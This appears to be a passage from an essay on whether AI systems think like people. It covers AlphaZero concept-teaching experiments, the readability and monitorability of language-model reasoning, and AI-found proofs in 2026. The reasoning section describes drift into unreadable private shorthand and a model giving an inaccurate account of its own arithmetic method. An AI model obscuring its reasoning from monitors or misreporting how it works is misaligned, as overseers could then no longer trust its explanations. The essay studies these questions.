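Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity after $t$ moves of a rejected line. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many patterns can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total weight, which usually involves few neurons.

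The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed about a quarter of the rest because human games represented those concepts as well as AlphaZero's games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

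| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. With only four players and no comparison group, the study is a proof of concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for surprising moves in general, though world champions already do that.

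In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and slowly build an advantage. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they rarely combine them like this. The researchers found it hard to say exactly what this puzzle had in common with others for the same concept.

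The grandmasters apparently learned these ideas from a few examples, which is some evidence that AI will think like us. People may have missed the ideas because of habit, such as reluctance to lose a queen, and not because of a limit of the human brain. But a machine did find, by itself, ideas that people had missed in centuries of play. The researchers also selected concepts that were teachable, then taught them to some of the best players alive, who still missed about half the puzzles. We can't tell how many of the discarded concepts people could learn, because the student in the teachability test was a network and many of those concepts may have been familiar or useless.

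In Benson-Tilsen's terms, the grandmasters acquired a twin of AlphaZero's concept, but only after researchers had isolated it and shown them the answers. To predict AlphaZero's moves by intuition, they would have needed the concept beforehand. So people may learn what an unfamiliar mind knows and still fail to predict what it will do next. This matters most for a system whose abilities are growing, because familiarity with its past behaviour then stops helping, according to the context-shift argument.

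### Whether written reasoning stays readable

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model learns from human text before reinforcement learning begins. Its written reasoning mostly starts out in ordinary language, and researchers can check whether it stays that way.

Sullivan and Koller collect several cases of models writing in ways that are hard to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model from 2025, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalising the mixture made the text more readable but the answers worse. Bilingual people also mix languages, so this isn't necessarily strange. The independent evaluator METR found a passage from OpenAI's GPT-5 that is harder to explain, with phrases such as "forging above" and "Ear illusions" that have no apparent meaning. Users of Claude complain about a milder problem, a dialect they call Claudish. For example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land"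 means that only owners can merge.

Some of the odd passages seem to be useful. In one study that Sullivan and Koller describe, removing the unreadable parts of models' reasoning made their answers considerably worse. The passages might carry information in a private shorthand, or just give the network more steps in which to compute. In another study, models could still use text with little loss after compressing it until people couldn't read it.

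Sullivan and Koller also ran an experiment with three small models on school math word problems. They trained each model five times to imitate written solutions and five times with reinforcement learning on the final answer. To measure readability, they gave other language models part of the reasoning, without the question, and checked how often those models could guess the answer the reasoning was leading to. Reinforcement learning made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma harder to follow than imitation did, but made almost no difference for Qwen.

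Before training, Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, though it often kept writing after it had answered. Llama could solve 8% and Gemma 3%. Sullivan and Koller conclude that a model's language drifts when it has to discover a new way of solving problems, but not when training only brings out what it can already do. That is plausible, but it rests on one exception among three models. The readers were also language models, which may have found the imitated solutions easier to follow because they had seen many like them. Llama and Gemma models trained in separate runs of reinforcement learning also had trouble following one another, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

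Their most pessimistic result is a proof that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can achieve. The result depends on their measure of drift, which is the second part of the prediction loss, the mismatch between people's probabilities and the model's for every combination of reasoning and answer. Tom, for example, answers 95 to his sum nine times in ten and 85 otherwise. If we ignore the working, a model that answers 95 with a probability of 0.999 has a drift of 0.37. At 0.999999 the drift is 1.06, and it keeps growing without limit as the model approaches perfect accuracy, even though the model could write flawless English throughout. The theorem therefore shows that a model can't be both perfectly accurate and as error-prone as people, but it leaves open whether the model's reasoning has to become unreadable.

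Sullivan and Koller answer that on very hard problems, human reasoning usually leads to wrong answers. A model that wrote the same reasoning and then answered correctly would mean something else by the words. But a model could instead write reasoning that many people could follow, though few would think of it.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make it easier to tell what a model is doing from its reasoning. But this improvement often levels off or declines with longer training, and reasoning is less revealing on harder tasks. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their written steps more closely, whatever their post-training. Greater size and longer reinforcement learning could therefore have opposite effects on how well a model's written reasoning reflects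 what it does.

Readability is also only a rough guide to how a system thinks. A mathematician's private notes may be unintelligible to everyone else, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a clear account of adding by carrying the 1 when it had used a different method.

### The proofs of 2026

AI systems now solve problems that defeated people for generations, which raises the question of whether their solutions look human. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original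 length. Both versions passed every check that Rubinstein (2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

Most of the length was therefore unnecessary, and it is little evidence of how alien the argument is. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge let the proof grow partly as a joke. Lean also requires steps that people leave out. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that human proofs often contain gaps and rely on what readers already know. Sernau's team also posted a readable edition, about four times as long as the compact one.

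Mathematicians can't yet follow all the ideas in the proof, but they have made a start. Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis mainly from one inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical terms. It doesn't prove those statements, so readers still depend on the Lean code for them. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians attended a talk on the proof in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Long human proofs can also take months to absorb, so it is too early to call this one incomprehensible.

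The ideas in the proof may turn out to be fairly familiar. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which searched far more chess moves than any person could. His judgement is tentative, because he isn't a mathematician and analysed the proof automatically. If he is right, the proof uses human concepts, but Claude found it by a process that no person could carry out.

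In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Human mathematicians invent new constructions too, so novelty alone doesn't make an idea inhuman. An expert could recognise what was new about this one, which suggests that people can understand at least part of the proof.

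Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", referring to a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that astonished commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, in a 2016 match. The comparison better illustrates how far AI has overtaken people than how differently it thinks. Any correct proof has to obey the same logic, whoever finds it, and this one builds on theorems that people had published. Alpöge also worked on it with Claude, although he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

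### Whether competition favours unfamiliar minds

If thinking like a person limits what an AI can do, developers who give it up may overtake those who keep it. They would face the same pressure as the organisation that employs only faithful uploads while its rival builds custom minds. In general, adding a requirement can never raise the best achievable score:

$$\max_{\pi \in H} R(\pi) \le \max_{\pi} R(\pi)$$

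where $H$ is the set of systems that think enough like us. In chess the difference was large. AlphaZero reliably beat the previous generation of programs, which relied on human knowledge of the game. But the inequality doesn't say how large the difference is elsewhere, and Sullivan and Koller's theorem doesn't either.

It also leaves out what customers will pay for. Suppose a correct answer is worth £100. An obscure system is right 90% of the time, but checking each answer costs £50. A system that reasons in a familiar way is right 85% of the time, and checking costs £10. After subtracting the cost of checking, an answer is worth £40 on average from the obscure system and £75 from the familiar one. If a computer can check either answer for £1, the obscure system's answers are worth more, at £89 against £84. Competition should therefore favour unfamiliar methods most in formal proof and some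 kinds of programming, where machines can check the results cheaply. It should favour familiar methods where a person has to judge the reasons, as when a doctor decides whether to follow an AI's advice.

People evidently value being able to understand AI. Users have built translators from Claudish into English, and Sernau's team produced a readable proof even though a computer could have checked the compact one. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) argues that the real aim of mathematics was always human understanding, for which proofs were a stand-in, and that universities should reward good explanations as they have rewarded new proofs. Hanson also argues from social roles that an AI has to fit in with the people it works with.

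However, a translator changes what users read without changing how Claude thinks. A company could use one system to solve problems by unfamiliar means and another to explain the solutions in plain English. Customers might be satisfied even if the explanations were misleading. Customers' desire to understand AI therefore puts more pressure on companies to make it talk like us than to make it think like us, unless customers can test the explanations. They can in mathematics, because a computer can check that the readable proof proves the theorem.

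Human data may keep AI closer to human thought. Developers still begin by pre-training models on human text, and Sullivan and Koller cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the model it started from. AlphaZero did not start from a model trained on human data. It could also generate as many games as it needed, each with a clear result, whereas an AI that comforts bereaved relatives can't learn whether it has succeeded without feedback from people. Developers will probably still need human data for work like that. They have less of it for problems that nobody has solved, where a model is more likely to need a new method of the kind that accompanied drifting language in Llama and Gemma.
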